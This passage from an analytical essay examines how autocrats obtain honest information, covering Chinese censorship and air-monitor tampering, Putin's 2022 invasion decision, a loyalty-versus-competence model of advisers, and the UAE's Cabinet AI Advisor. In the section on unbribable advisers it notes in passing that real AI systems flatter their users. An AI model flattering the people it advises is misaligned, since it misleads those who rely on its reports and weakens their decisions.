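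The ruler still decides what to do with the results. Officials have a good reason to be honest if he acts on every case, but if he mainly uses the evidence against people he already distrusts, they learn to be loyal instead. An accurate list of corrupt officials then helps him frighten them but doesn't improve how they govern.

### What people hide from a machine

People, unlike particles in the air, change their behaviour when they are measured. This is the problem behind the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", an idea that the political scientist Eddie Yang proposed and has tested on Chinese censorship. A system that deletes forbidden posts has to learn from examples what criticism looks like, and frightened people provide fewer examples. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a paper Yang presented in 2025, reports that the AI's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during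 political crises. Collecting more data could not easily solve this.

His experiment was about finding forbidden posts, which is not the same as estimating how popular a ruler is. But an adviser trying to estimate popularity would have a similar problem. Suppose 2% of posts criticize the ruler, and everyone who is too afraid to criticize him posts praise instead. The true share of critics is

share of critical posts / share of critics who dare to speak

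| Share of critics who dare to speak | True share of critics |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 3% | 67% |

With a million more posts, the adviser could estimate the 2% more precisely, but it still couldn't determine which row is right. That depends on how many people are hiding their views, and those people have good reason not to admit it.

Eddie Yang found that data from freer countries helped the censorship system. A machine can learn what criticism looks like by training on what Chinese people write freely abroad. That would help an AI adviser recognize complaints, but it would not show how many people in China share them.

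Training data can also bias an AI adviser in the ruler's favour. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media can shape what chatbots say by becoming part of their training data. A ruler who asked such a chatbot whether his policies were working could get his own newspapers' opinion back and think it was independent, much as Prendergast's boss does with his yes-men.

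An AI adviser may do better with behavior that people do not think of as political. Chinese citizens who would never have criticized the government over smog still searched for face masks, and an adviser could learn a lot from such searches or from how quickly people move their savings abroad. Once people find out that the government treats this behavior as a sign of disloyalty, they start hiding it too.

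In the model of the dictator's dilemma by Gehlbach and colleagues, the opposition sees the same cheering crowd as the ruler and also has to guess whether he is popular. The ruler can call out the security forces, which is expensive but keeps him in power, or save the money and hope that nobody rises against him. In the table, both sides start by thinking there is a 30% chance that he is popular. The opposition will rise if, after seeing a cheering crowd, it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 40%. All the numbers are invented.

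| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a ruler who got cheers is popular | Chance he survives without troops | Value of power after paying for troops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 81% | 100% | 10% | No troops |
| Medium | 50% | 46% | 46% | 40% | No troops, and hope |
| Heavy | 90% | 32% | 32% | 80% | Troops |

The opposition believes the cheers only when repression is mild, so an unpopular ruler survives without troops only in that case. With these numbers, the dictator's dilemma begins when an unpopular ruler has more than about a 29% chance of hearing cheers.

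The ruler in the middle row would gain most from an AI adviser that somehow knew his true popularity, because he would otherwise be gambling. But the opposition would still not know it, and Gehlbach and colleagues stress that the dilemma is largely about what the opposition believes. If he left his troops in barracks because the adviser had told him he was safe, his opponents might think he was bluffing and rise anyway. A managed election would help him more here, because the opposition also sees the result.

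### What officials did about the air monitors

Automation gave the central government much more reliable air readings, but city leaders still wanted promotion. The government judged a city by the average reading at its monitoring stations, so leaders had an incentive to clean the air around the stations first. For example, a city might have ten equal districts, two of which have stations, and ten inspection teams that can each cut pollution in one district by 2%.

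| | Fall near the stations | Fall elsewhere | Reported fall | True average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team in each district | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five teams in each district with a station | 10% | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The second city looks five times as successful, although all of its readings are accurate. Its true fall would probably be less than 2%, because a fifth team in the same district would have less to clean up.

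Using satellite data, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that after monitoring was automated, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in areas without monitors. The effect on whole cities was small and could have been zero. In a summary of the study, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), they report 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly set out special measures near the monitors, such as limits on traffic or coal use. The air near monitors also became more humid, which suggests that someone was spraying water to settle the dust.

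Other evidence is more favourable to the monitors. Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 mostly smaller cities that got their first monitors in 2015. Local governments became 60% more likely to punish firms within 10 km of a monitor, compared with firms farther away in the same city. But each additional monitor also increased enforcement across the whole city by about 20% and reduced pollution, measured by satellite, by about 3%. Central rules set the number of monitors by a city's population and size, so the researchers could compare cities just above and just below the cut-offs.

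These results conflict less than they appear to, because Lin Yang and colleagues estimated the average effect of automation, while Axbard and Deng estimated the effect of adding one monitor. A city with many monitors has fewer places where pollution goes unrecorded, so it gains less by cleaning up only near them. More monitors, or satellites that cover the whole city, should therefore reduce this kind of cheating.

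Some officials also tampered with the equipment. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government transferred the stations from the cities to six private companies that it chose and paid. This seemed to leave city leaders with no influence over the readings, and Axbard and Deng found that the readings then matched satellite measurements more closely.

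But the same companies also sold monitoring equipment and services to cities. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began buying more from whichever company ran their stations. Among city-company pairs that did business at some point, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%, when the company was running that city's stations. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellites showed no clear change. Rain also lowered the readings less than before, as one would expect if somebody was already spraying water near the stations.

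The cities then changed whom they punished. Firms 30 to 45 km from a station became more likely to be penalized for air pollution, while the larger and dirtier firms close to a station did not. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in the more polluted cities with such contracts, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the expected improvement in air quality. That range is too wide to rely on, and it depends on another study's estimate of the expected improvement. The cities also chose when to sign contracts, and satellite readings follow ground readings only loosely, so a small real improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of these changes together.

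The automated monitors removed most of the false reporting, but not all of it. Before automation, the average gap between reported and true pollution was about a third of the true level. Afterwards, the gap was at most 5%, and it appeared only in the cities that had signed such contracts.

China's air has also become much cleaner. Greenstone and colleagues note that haze measured by satellite was already falling between 2011 and 2016. Satellite-based estimates put fine-particle pollution in the early 2020s about 40% below its 2013 level. But the improvement was less steady than the official figures suggested. Fisman and colleagues found that satellite readings for each month's worst days were flat from 2016 to 2018, while the stations reported further progress. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from better monitoring, because the government was also closing coal, steel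 and cement capacity. Still, the government would have had trouble enforcing its targets with figures that were wrong by a third.

The same ambition for promotion seems to have produced both the clean-up and the cheating. Axbard and Deng found that monitors increased enforcement only where the mayor was young enough to be promoted. In Fisman and colleagues' data, the suspicious contracts appeared where the city's party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and disappeared at 58, when promotion becomes unlikely. If Beijing had stopped rewarding officials for clean air, they would have had less reason both to cheat and to clean the air. The incentive failure comes back after a machine has removed most of the information failure, because officials manipulate a measurement once the ruler trusts it enough to base careers on it.

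An AI adviser could help Beijing respond faster. It could compare satellite and ground station readings every day, identify the cities where they differed, and suggest judging leaders on air quality across the whole city. Beijing would still need officials to fine polluters, unless it automated that job too. The adviser could also recommend banning the companies that run the stations from selling to cities whose air they monitor. Beijing could have made that rule in 2016 without AI, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that fewer companies would then have been willing to run the stations.

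## Russia's 2022 invasion and the choice of loyal over competent advisers

China could automate its air monitoring, but Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, had to rely on people to tell him how hard Ukrainians would fight, because no instrument could measure that. On 24 February 2022 he sent his army into Ukraine, apparently expecting the government in Kyiv to fall quickly, and started a war that was still undecided four years later. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin think he got bad advice because frightened rulers have good reasons to choose weak advisers. Their model explains some of the failure, but Putin also seems to have ignored some good advice.

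### Who knew about the plan

Most accounts of the decision to invade rely on anonymous sources. In December 2022 the New York Times published an investigation based partly on interviews with Putin's associates. They said he had decided in near total isolation, without consulting experts who thought the war was foolish, and that even some of his closest advisers did not know until the invasion began.

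The Financial Times reported much the same two months later. According to its report, summarized in Ukrainska Pravda's *All gone horribly wrong* (2023), the Kremlin's senior leadership learned of the invasion from television that morning. Later that day an oligarch asked Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, how Putin could have planned something so big with so few people. Lavrov replied that Putin had three advisers: Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great. The remark has become famous, but its source is unnamed.

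Three days before the invasion, Putin asked his security council on television whether Russia should recognize two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine. An extract from the Financial Times article, in RealClearWorld's *Blundering Into Ukraine, Then Doubling Down* (2023), says that the members still didn't know what he intended. At least one member, Dmitry Kozak, had apparently guessed. Kozak was the deputy head of Putin's administration and had worked with him since the 1990s. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sole Putin aide to openly oppose invasion of Ukraine reportedly resigns* (2025) cites the political analyst Arkady Dubnov, who says that Kozak spoke against an invasion for forty minutes, that no other member did, and that the official transcript leaves the speech out.

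The New York Times published further details in December 2025, again from unnamed sources. According to a summary by Charter 97 (2025), Kozak had written Putin a long memo before the war, warning among other things that Sweden and Finland might join NATO. In the closed part of the council meeting, he said that Ukraine would resist, that sanctions would be harsh and that Russia's position in the world would get much worse. Early in the war he refused an order to demand Kyiv's surrender, and said he was ready to be arrested or shot.

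If this is accurate, Kozak was right about nearly everything. Meduza's *Former Kremlin deputy chief of staff reportedly wrote Putin letter condemning war* (2025) cites its own source for his opposition in February 2022, so that claim does not depend on one newspaper. The account of the memo is less certain, because reports of its predictions appeared only after both countries had joined NATO. The exiled journalist Alexander Plyushchev, quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Key Putin ally set out liberal reform proposals before leaving Kremlin role* (2025), also suspects that the leaks were meant to block Kozak's return or weaken his allies.

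Putin's spokesman confirmed Kozak's resignation in September 2025 and called it voluntary. The independent Russian outlet Agentstvo reported that Kozak gave Putin a letter criticizing the war, but The Moscow Times (2025) could not confirm that the letter exists. 112.ua's *Former Putin ally called the war in Ukraine a mistake* reports that he had already lost most of his responsibilities by then, citing three people close to the Kremlin and two Western sources who spoke to the New York Times.

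The head of foreign intelligence also had reservations. A report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that he had asked Putin to delay the invasion because his service needed more time to prepare. Putin refused, according to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* (2023), a copy of a BBC article on the report. The request gave Putin a reason to ask more questions, although it was not a warning that the plan would fail.

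### What the security service reported

The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB, collected much of Putin's intelligence on Ukraine. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (Miller and Belton, Washington Post, 2022) reports that days before the invasion, FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their house keys behind, because the officers expected to move in. The Washington Post's *5 things you need to know about Russia's intelligence failures* adds that the FSB had assured officials that Ukraine's government would fall quickly, and had at least two pro-Russian governments ready to replace it.

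Polls conducted for the FSB before the war showed that Ukrainians would oppose an invasion and that many would fight, according to Orange News, which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting. In one poll, 48% were ready to defend the country. That is well over ten million adults, though a reader hoping for a quick victory could have noticed that it was less than half. Ukrainian and Western officials told the Post that the FSB kept telling the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome the Russians. Nobody has established whether the FSB passed on the polls.

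The FSB wasn't bad at every part of its job. RUSI's researchers found that Russia's services had recruited a large network of agents in Ukraine, and that much of it survived the invasion and kept supplying information. In a passage quoted in RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023), they describe a habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors. The spies had said that their agents would help the invaders. But an agent who will sell information may not be willing to help an invading army, and the spies could easily leave that difference out of their reports.

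Putin had also made his own opinion clear in a long article published in the summer of 2021, which argued that Ukrainians were naturally the same people as Russians and that Western governments had turned them against Moscow. The analyst Andrea Kendall-Taylor told the Press Herald that this view led Putin and others to believe that removing President Volodymyr Zelensky would bring out widespread pro-Russian feeling. FSB officers therefore knew which opinion to report back, like the workers in Prendergast's model.

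Investigative journalists at the Russian outlet IStories blamed the FSB's "fifth department", led by Sergey Beseda. Their unnamed sources in the security services said its officers were known for "selling air" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *IStories*, 2022). Early in the war there were reports that Beseda was under house arrest, but American officials later said they had seen no sign that Putin had held anyone responsible. Andrei Soldatov, who writes about Russia's security services, told RFE/RL that the Kremlin wanted to give the impression that no one had been held responsible, because officially everything was going to plan.

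Official accounts of the decision have only become more favourable. According to *Кобяков* (2026), a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, Putin's adviser Anton Kobyakov said in August 2026 that the invasion showed the leadership's foresight. He said that Russian soldiers had found documents in an abandoned Ukrainian headquarters that gave 8 March 2022 as the date of a planned Ukrainian attack, and that Russia could not allow a repeat of 22 June 1941, when Germany invaded after Stalin had refused to believe true warnings. Kobyakov was using that failure to justify acting on a doubtful warning. Even if the documents were genuine, the soldiers found them after the invasion had begun, so they cannot have influenced Putin's decision. In October General Andrei Gurulyov gave a different explanation in Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта причина начала СВО в 2022 году* (2026), saying that Russia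 could have started the war in 2019 but needed better weapons first. Saddam's officers had to defend his invasion of Kuwait in much the same way.

The FSB's false confidence was an information failure. But Putin also seems to have had Kozak's warnings, and he could have asked his foreign minister. If the reports about Kozak are broadly right, the decision to invade was at least as much a failure of judgment. *The autocrat's intelligence paradox* treats the decision as part of a wider pattern in which autocrats depend heavily on their intelligence services but struggle to use them well in foreign policy.

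### Why an able adviser is easier to buy

Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) introduced the idea that able ministers are dangerous because they know when to change sides. The March 2026 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* builds a new model around that idea.

In any period the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, but he does not know whether he is. He can take precautions, which have some downside, and he loses power only if he is vulnerable and has taken none. To find out whether he is vulnerable, he hires an adviser of competence *θ*, the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1.

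Suppose the adviser sees signs of danger. If he reports them, the ruler takes precautions, survives and pays him a wage *w*. If he says that all is well, the ruler does nothing. If the danger is real, the ruler then falls and the new ruler rewards the adviser with *R*. If it is not, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment *π*. The ruler knows *w* and *π* but not *R*, because he cannot tell how friendly the adviser is with the opposition.

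So the adviser has to ask how much he trusts his own reading. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the danger is real is

*P* = *qθ* / (*qθ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*))

Lying brings him *R* with probability *P* and costs him *π* with probability 1 − *P*, while the truth brings *w* for certain. Comparing the two, he stays loyal only if

*R* ≤ *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)] × (*w* + *π*)

Let *q* be 0.2, *w* be 1 and *π* be 4. The limit is then about 14.3 for a mediocre adviser with *θ* at 0.6 and about 3.2 for an able one with *θ* at 0.9. The opposition would have to offer the mediocre adviser more than fourteen times his wage, because he knows that his alarm is probably false and that, if it is, he will have to face the ruler he betrayed. The able adviser would accept much less because he is fairly sure that the ruler will fall.

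Harsher punishment does not solve this. When *θ* is 1, the second part of the formula disappears and the limit is the wage, because an adviser who is certain that the ruler will fall does not fear the ruler's punishment.

The ruler therefore has two ways to fall: the adviser may miss the danger, or he may see it and lie. The total chance is

*q*(1 − *θ*) + *qθ* × (chance that *R* is above the limit)

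The table assumes, purely for illustration, that *R* averages 3 and that large rewards are increasingly rare (an exponential distribution).

| Competence (*θ*) | Chance that his alarm is correct | Highest *R* at which he stays loyal | Chance he lies when he sees danger | Chance the ruler falls | Chance the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 14.3 | 1% | 8.1% | 44% |
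| 0.8 | 50% | 6.0 | 14% | 6.2% | 28% |
| 0.85 | 59% | 4.5 | 22% | 6.8% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 3.2 | 34% | 8.1% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 72% | 14.3% | 6% |

The perfectly competent adviser is the most dangerous to the ruler, and the adviser with a competence of 0.9 is no safer than the one at 0.6. A ruler who cared only about survival would choose the one at 0.8. More competent advisers still save him money on precautions because they raise fewer false alarms.

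A ruler with two advisers can risk appointing more competent people, because each adviser is less sure that a betrayal will succeed than a sole adviser would be. Egorov and Sonin show that the basic trade-off between loyalty and competence remains.

### How repression makes advice worse

Egorov and Sonin prove that the worse losing power would be for a ruler, the less competent the adviser he always chooses. The difference is small with the numbers in the table, where the best adviser is the one at 0.85 if losing power would be six times as bad as paying for precautions, and the one at 0.8 if it would be ten times as bad.

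A ruler can raise these stakes himself. In the model, whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to kill the loser. Killing him makes a new challenge less likely in the next period. But it also gives the winner a permanent reputation for killing, so anyone who later overthrows him will kill him too, for fear of what he would do if he came back. Losing power is now much more dangerous for him, so he hires a more loyal and less able adviser. He also has no further reason to spare anyone, because his reputation cannot get worse.

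If all rulers expect to be killed when they lose power, no matter what they do, they gain nothing by sparing a rival, so a cycle of killing can always sustain itself. Under some conditions, a milder pattern can also last, in which losers survive and sometimes return to power. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once. Rulers in such a system can risk appointing competent advisers.

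More effective repression makes the advisers worse still, and AI could improve surveillance as well as advice. If cameras and software help a ruler crush his opponents, the model suggests he will choose even less competent people for the jobs that humans still do.

The model predicts that a long-serving ruler may replace brilliant people with loyal ones over time, which fits Putin reasonably well. Egorov and Sonin note that over a quarter of a century he came to rely more on old personal connections and gave high government positions to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

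The model fits the invasion itself less closely. In the model, a bad adviser lies in order to bring the ruler down, and nobody seriously suggests that Beseda wanted Putin to fall. Egorov and Sonin reply that a ruler who has chosen weak advisers for his own safety also gets poor advice on everything else. That seems right, but the ruler in their model always does what his adviser recommends, whereas Putin apparently overruled Kozak, an adviser of long-proven loyalty who told him the truth. The model can explain why the FSB's Ukraine reports were poor, but it explains much less about why Kozak's warning failed. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin himself called the 2011 version a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

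### Evidence for the trade-off

Researchers have found signs of the loyalty-competence trade-off in several cases, mostly in China. Egorov and Sonin cite Victor Shih's 2022 book, in which he argues that Mao in his later years deliberately surrounded himself with weak and politically tainted colleagues. They also cite Daniel Mattingly's 2024 study of Chinese military appointments, which found that leaders favoured loyal officers when the main threat was domestic and able ones when it was foreign. This roughly matches the model's prediction, since a leader needs able generals most against a foreign army and has more to fear from them when the threat is domestic.

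A third study on their list, by Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim in 2015, found that economic growth helped Chinese provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they already had personal ties to the top leadership. Rulers may be willing to reward ability in people they trust, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence probably matters most when a ruler trusts few people.

Subordinates can also be loyal because they lack alternatives. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, builds a model in which subordinates choose how loyal to be. An able finance minister can hope to serve the next government, but a bodyguard whom the ruler has made a governor probably cannot, so the bodyguard has more reason to keep the ruler in power.

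The evidence is thinner for Egorov and Sonin's newer claim, that repression leads rulers to choose worse advisers over time. They cite research showing that autocrats increasingly pursue bad policies towards the end of their rule, but age, overconfidence or a weakening economy could produce the same pattern. They also mention an apparent exception, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, who appointed capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, nearly twenty years after winning the civil war. Repression had fallen sharply by then, which fits the model, but this is only one case.

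### When the adviser could become the ruler

The adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model can betray the ruler but not replace him. Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja model an adviser who can seize power himself. According to their abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents bring the ruler more income but are more dangerous, partly because an able usurper could expect to keep the power he seized. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) adds that a coup may be a subordinate's only real alternative to obedience, since resigning can mean prison or death.

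Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, names three kinds of relationship between ruler and deputy after historical examples. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. Incompetent rulers with a lot to steal tend to govern without a deputy because they can't be sure of beating one in a fight for power. Stalin had Vyacheslav Molotov, who was neither a fool nor brilliant enough to be a threat. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, was capable enough himself to rely for years on the very able İsmet İnönü.

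So better rulers get better help, and the worst get none, contrary to the usual view that every dictator wants mediocre advisers. This gives some reason for hope, because a ruler who became better at defeating plots could risk appointing abler ministers.

### What changes if nobody can bribe the adviser

Neither model includes a machine, but it is easy to add one to Egorov and Sonin's. An AI adviser with no aims of its own has no use for *R*, so it never lies about danger. The ruler then falls only when it makes an honest mistake, and the chance of that is

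*q*(1 − *θ*)

| Competence (*θ*) | Chance the ruler falls with a human adviser | Chance the ruler falls with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.1% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 8.1% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 0% |

With a human adviser, the safest level of competence in the table was 0.8. With the AI, more competence is always better, so the trade-off disappears and even a terrified ruler wants the best adviser he can get. If frightened rulers make bad decisions mainly because they dare not hire good advisers, an AI adviser would remove the main cause of those decisions.

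But the ruler has to believe that nobody can bribe the machine, and people still have to build it, run it and supply it with information. An engineer who could alter its reports would be in the same position as the vizier, with his own *R*. A ruler who worried about this might choose loyal but mediocre engineers and end up with a worse machine, which is the same trade-off he faced with his advisers. Engineers may be easier to check than ministers, since several teams could test the same system separately, but a ruler who can't judge their work would have to trust somebody's word that the tests were separate. Real AI systems can also flatter their users even when nobody has been bribed.

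A perfect adviser could make repression worse. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler's only reason to spare his rivals is that he might lose power, and whoever overthrows him may then spare him. In the model, a ruler with a perfect adviser never loses a struggle, so he no longer has that reason. Killing his rivals also means fewer challenges, so he spends less money on precautions. Real rulers can lose power in ways the model leaves out, such as illness or a palace coup, so they would probably still hesitate somewhat.

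The ruler would also still need generals to lead his troops and officers to report on them. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* describes a cascade of Russian intelligence failures at every level of command, and an AI adviser in the Kremlin could not have made each colonel report honestly on his own regiment. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries had fought for Russia in Ukraine, sent them towards Moscow in a revolt that he then called off. A ruler who fears such a revolt will still have reason to choose loyal commanders over able ones, however good his adviser is. By the reasoning of Gehlbach and his colleagues, an adviser that was good at detecting plots might let him risk abler generals. But its warnings could also make him see plots everywhere, so it is hard to say how far he would go.

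### What it could have told Putin

Before the invasion, an AI adviser could have given Putin expert criticism without risking a leak, as it could have done for Argentina's junta. It could have asked to see the FSB's polls and pointed out that a network of agents is weak evidence of how millions of other people will behave. It could also have told him that harsh sanctions were likely.

An AI adviser would have had more trouble predicting how the fighting would go. Western analysts with no reason to fear Putin also overrated the Russian army and underrated Ukraine's ability to resist. An adviser as good as the best human experts might have made the same mistake, though it would probably have been less certain than the FSB. Experts misjudged Putin as well. Tuncdogan (2025), in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk*, recalls that hours before the first strikes, major media outlets were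 still arguing that an invasion was unlikely because the consequences seemed too severe for Putin to accept.

Those analysts may have been roughly right about the costs but misjudged how much Putin wanted Ukraine. An essay from the Kennan Institute, an American research centre on Russia and its neighbours, describes his thinking as a "rational irrationality" based on a biased reading of real facts. He underestimated Western unity and Ukraine's resilience and overestimated his own army, but these beliefs were not absurd after several earlier successes. He also had reason not to wait, since Ukraine's military budget grew from 3% of Russia's in 2013 to 11% in 2020, according to Johnson's Russia List's *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?*. On this view, the invasion was a gamble that made sense given his goals but went wrong. Egorov and Sonin disagree and count it among the historical decisions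 that come closest to unforced errors.

Suppose that a quick victory was worth *G* to Putin and that a long war would cost him *L*. The gamble made sense to him if the chance of a quick victory was above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

In the table, *L* is 20, the FSB tells him the chance is 80%, and an honest adviser tells him it is 30%. All these numbers are invented.

| Value of a quick victory to Putin (*G*) | Chance of victory he needs | After the FSB's report | After honest advice |
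|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | Does not invade | Does not invade |
| 10 | 67% | Invades | Does not invade |
| 60 | 25% | Invades | Invades |

Honest advice prevents the war only in the middle row. In the bottom row, Putin wants Ukraine so much that he would accept poor odds. He would also accept them if *L* were low, and his own losses from a long war were much smaller than his country's. Weeks's research also suggests that personalist rulers survive most of the wars they lose.

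The best clue to how much Putin wanted may be his reported rejection of an agreement early in the war. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in UNN's *The only one who was against the war with Ukraine*, Kozak had negotiated terms that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. If that had been Putin's main aim, he could have achieved it within weeks, so he probably wanted much more, which would put him nearer the bottom row. But he may also have refused because he still believed the FSB and thought Kyiv was about to fall.

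## The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser to the cabinet

None of these rulers had an AI adviser, but the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now does. On 2 September 2026 it approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, which seems to be the most developed system of its kind in any autocracy. The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies. The ruler of Abu Dhabi, which has most of the oil, is its president, and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is its prime minister. The country has no political parties, and citizens cannot vote the government out.

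The fullest official description of the system is the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system has 32 specialized AI advisers. They analyse the policies, laws and programmes that come before the cabinet, compare them with practice abroad, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations. They will also work with ministers 24 hours a day to follow up decisions. tbreak (2026), a technology site relaying a report in the Emirati newspaper The National, adds that the system will connect new topics with past cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on each subject.

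At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system that uses AI agents to help issue its decisions. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps instead of answering one question at a time. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The media office did not explain whether the agents will only draft and circulate decisions or could issue routine ones themselves. If they can issue decisions, they may matter more than the 32 advisers, because they would be doing more than advising.

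### Plans and practice

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed had already announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as already a member of those boards. Officials did not mention this system when they launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which could be the same system under a new name, a replacement for it or an addition to it.

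The clearest sign of actual use comes from Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's own cabinet, which held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform in September 2026. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools shaped the discussion of important public programmes. Al Bayan (2026) reports that the council decided to expand a liveability strategy and a nurseries project, and to start a reproductive health programme. Neither headline account shows what the AI recommended, or whether the council would have decided differently without it.

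The federal government also wants AI agents to do much of its routine work. The cabinet approved a platform for this, FedAI, on 25 November 2026, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Federal bodies will use it to build and run AI systems on the government's own infrastructure, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). FedAI's first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud.

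The government aims to move half of federal services and operations to AI agents within two years, apparently counting from an announcement in April 2026. It is unclear how half would be measured. The Dubai Media Office refers to services and operations, while Wamda refers to sectors, services and processes. The government offers 1,633 digital services, which handled 308 million transactions in 2025. If each service counted equally, the government could meet the target by moving the 817 least-used services to agents, which would change little for most users.

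Progress so far is modest. Middle East AI News describes a taskforce for the project in *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, and reports that four agents were working by May 2026 and that 50 federal bodies began building their own in June. The government also plans to train 80,000 employees. Ministers reviewed the first phase in September, and Al Bayan reported that it had focused on training staff, listing and assessing government services, and setting priorities. These steps are sensible, but they do not yet show that agents can run half a government.

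### Who controls the adviser and who can question it

The cabinet adviser bases its recommendations on what the Dubai Media Office calls "an approved set of inputs and sources". Restricting the sources is sensible because it keeps confidential papers separate from the open internet and makes it harder for outsiders to feed the system false information. But the office did not say who approves the list. The ministry that wants a project will presumably also write much of the material the adviser reads about it. If that ministry can keep an unfavourable survey off the list, the adviser will be no better informed than the ruler whose summary left out the problems with the rock beneath his dam.

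The office did not name an operator either. Middle East AI News reports that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president and the president's brother, oversees the wider AI project, and that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs its taskforce. They may also control the cabinet adviser, but the official statement does not confirm this.

It also gives no procedure for a minister who disagrees with a recommendation and wants to see the basis for it. Citizens probably cannot see the recommendations, since the system's principles include keeping cabinet matters confidential. Members of a government programme for Emirati experts told Al Bayan that the adviser would support ministers without replacing human decisions. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, said AI's growing role in policy must come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability, but he did not describe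 any already in force.

### Whether it works

On the day of the launch, the media office announced many measured results, including the 341,000 native trees the government had tagged, but none for the adviser. That is reasonable for a new system. The earlier system had more time to produce results. Middle East AI News reports that a successful trial in cabinet meetings preceded the 2025 announcement, but its account of the plan gives no figures for the trial.

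In April 2025 the cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services through AI, according to the Dubai Media Office. Middle East AI News says this system is meant to speed up law-making by up to 70%. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Cabinet Launches AI Advisor System With 32 Specialised Agents* reports the same 70% as a result achieved in trials, but it credits Middle East AI News, so an aim may have been misreported as a result.

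Speed is a poor measure of good advice, even if the government has achieved it. If a law takes 70% less time, the same staff can produce about 3.3 times as many laws. At that rate, the share of bad laws would have to fall by 70% to keep their number from rising.

A fair test would compare decisions made with the adviser and without it. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of decisions turn out well without it and *p*₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that is not there, the cabinet would need in each group about

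7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions. If the adviser raised the success rate from 70% to 80%, that would be about 290 decisions with it and 290 without, chosen at random. Some would take years to judge. A quicker way would be to store the adviser's estimates of each policy's cost and effects, and compare them later with what happened. This would show whether its forecasts are any good, though not whether ministers act on them, and it would depend on honest figures from the ministries.

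### The four failures

Since the government has not published the adviser's work, only the design can be compared with the four failures.

| Failure | What the design offers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Checks proposals against past decisions and approved sources | Facts that officials keep out of those sources |
| Judgment | Estimates effects across the whole government and compares foreign experience | Ministers' freedom to ignore the result |
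| Incentive | Follows up whether officials carry out decisions | Rewards for reporting success |
| Correction | Can tell the cabinet that a policy is failing | Nobody can overrule or replace the rulers |

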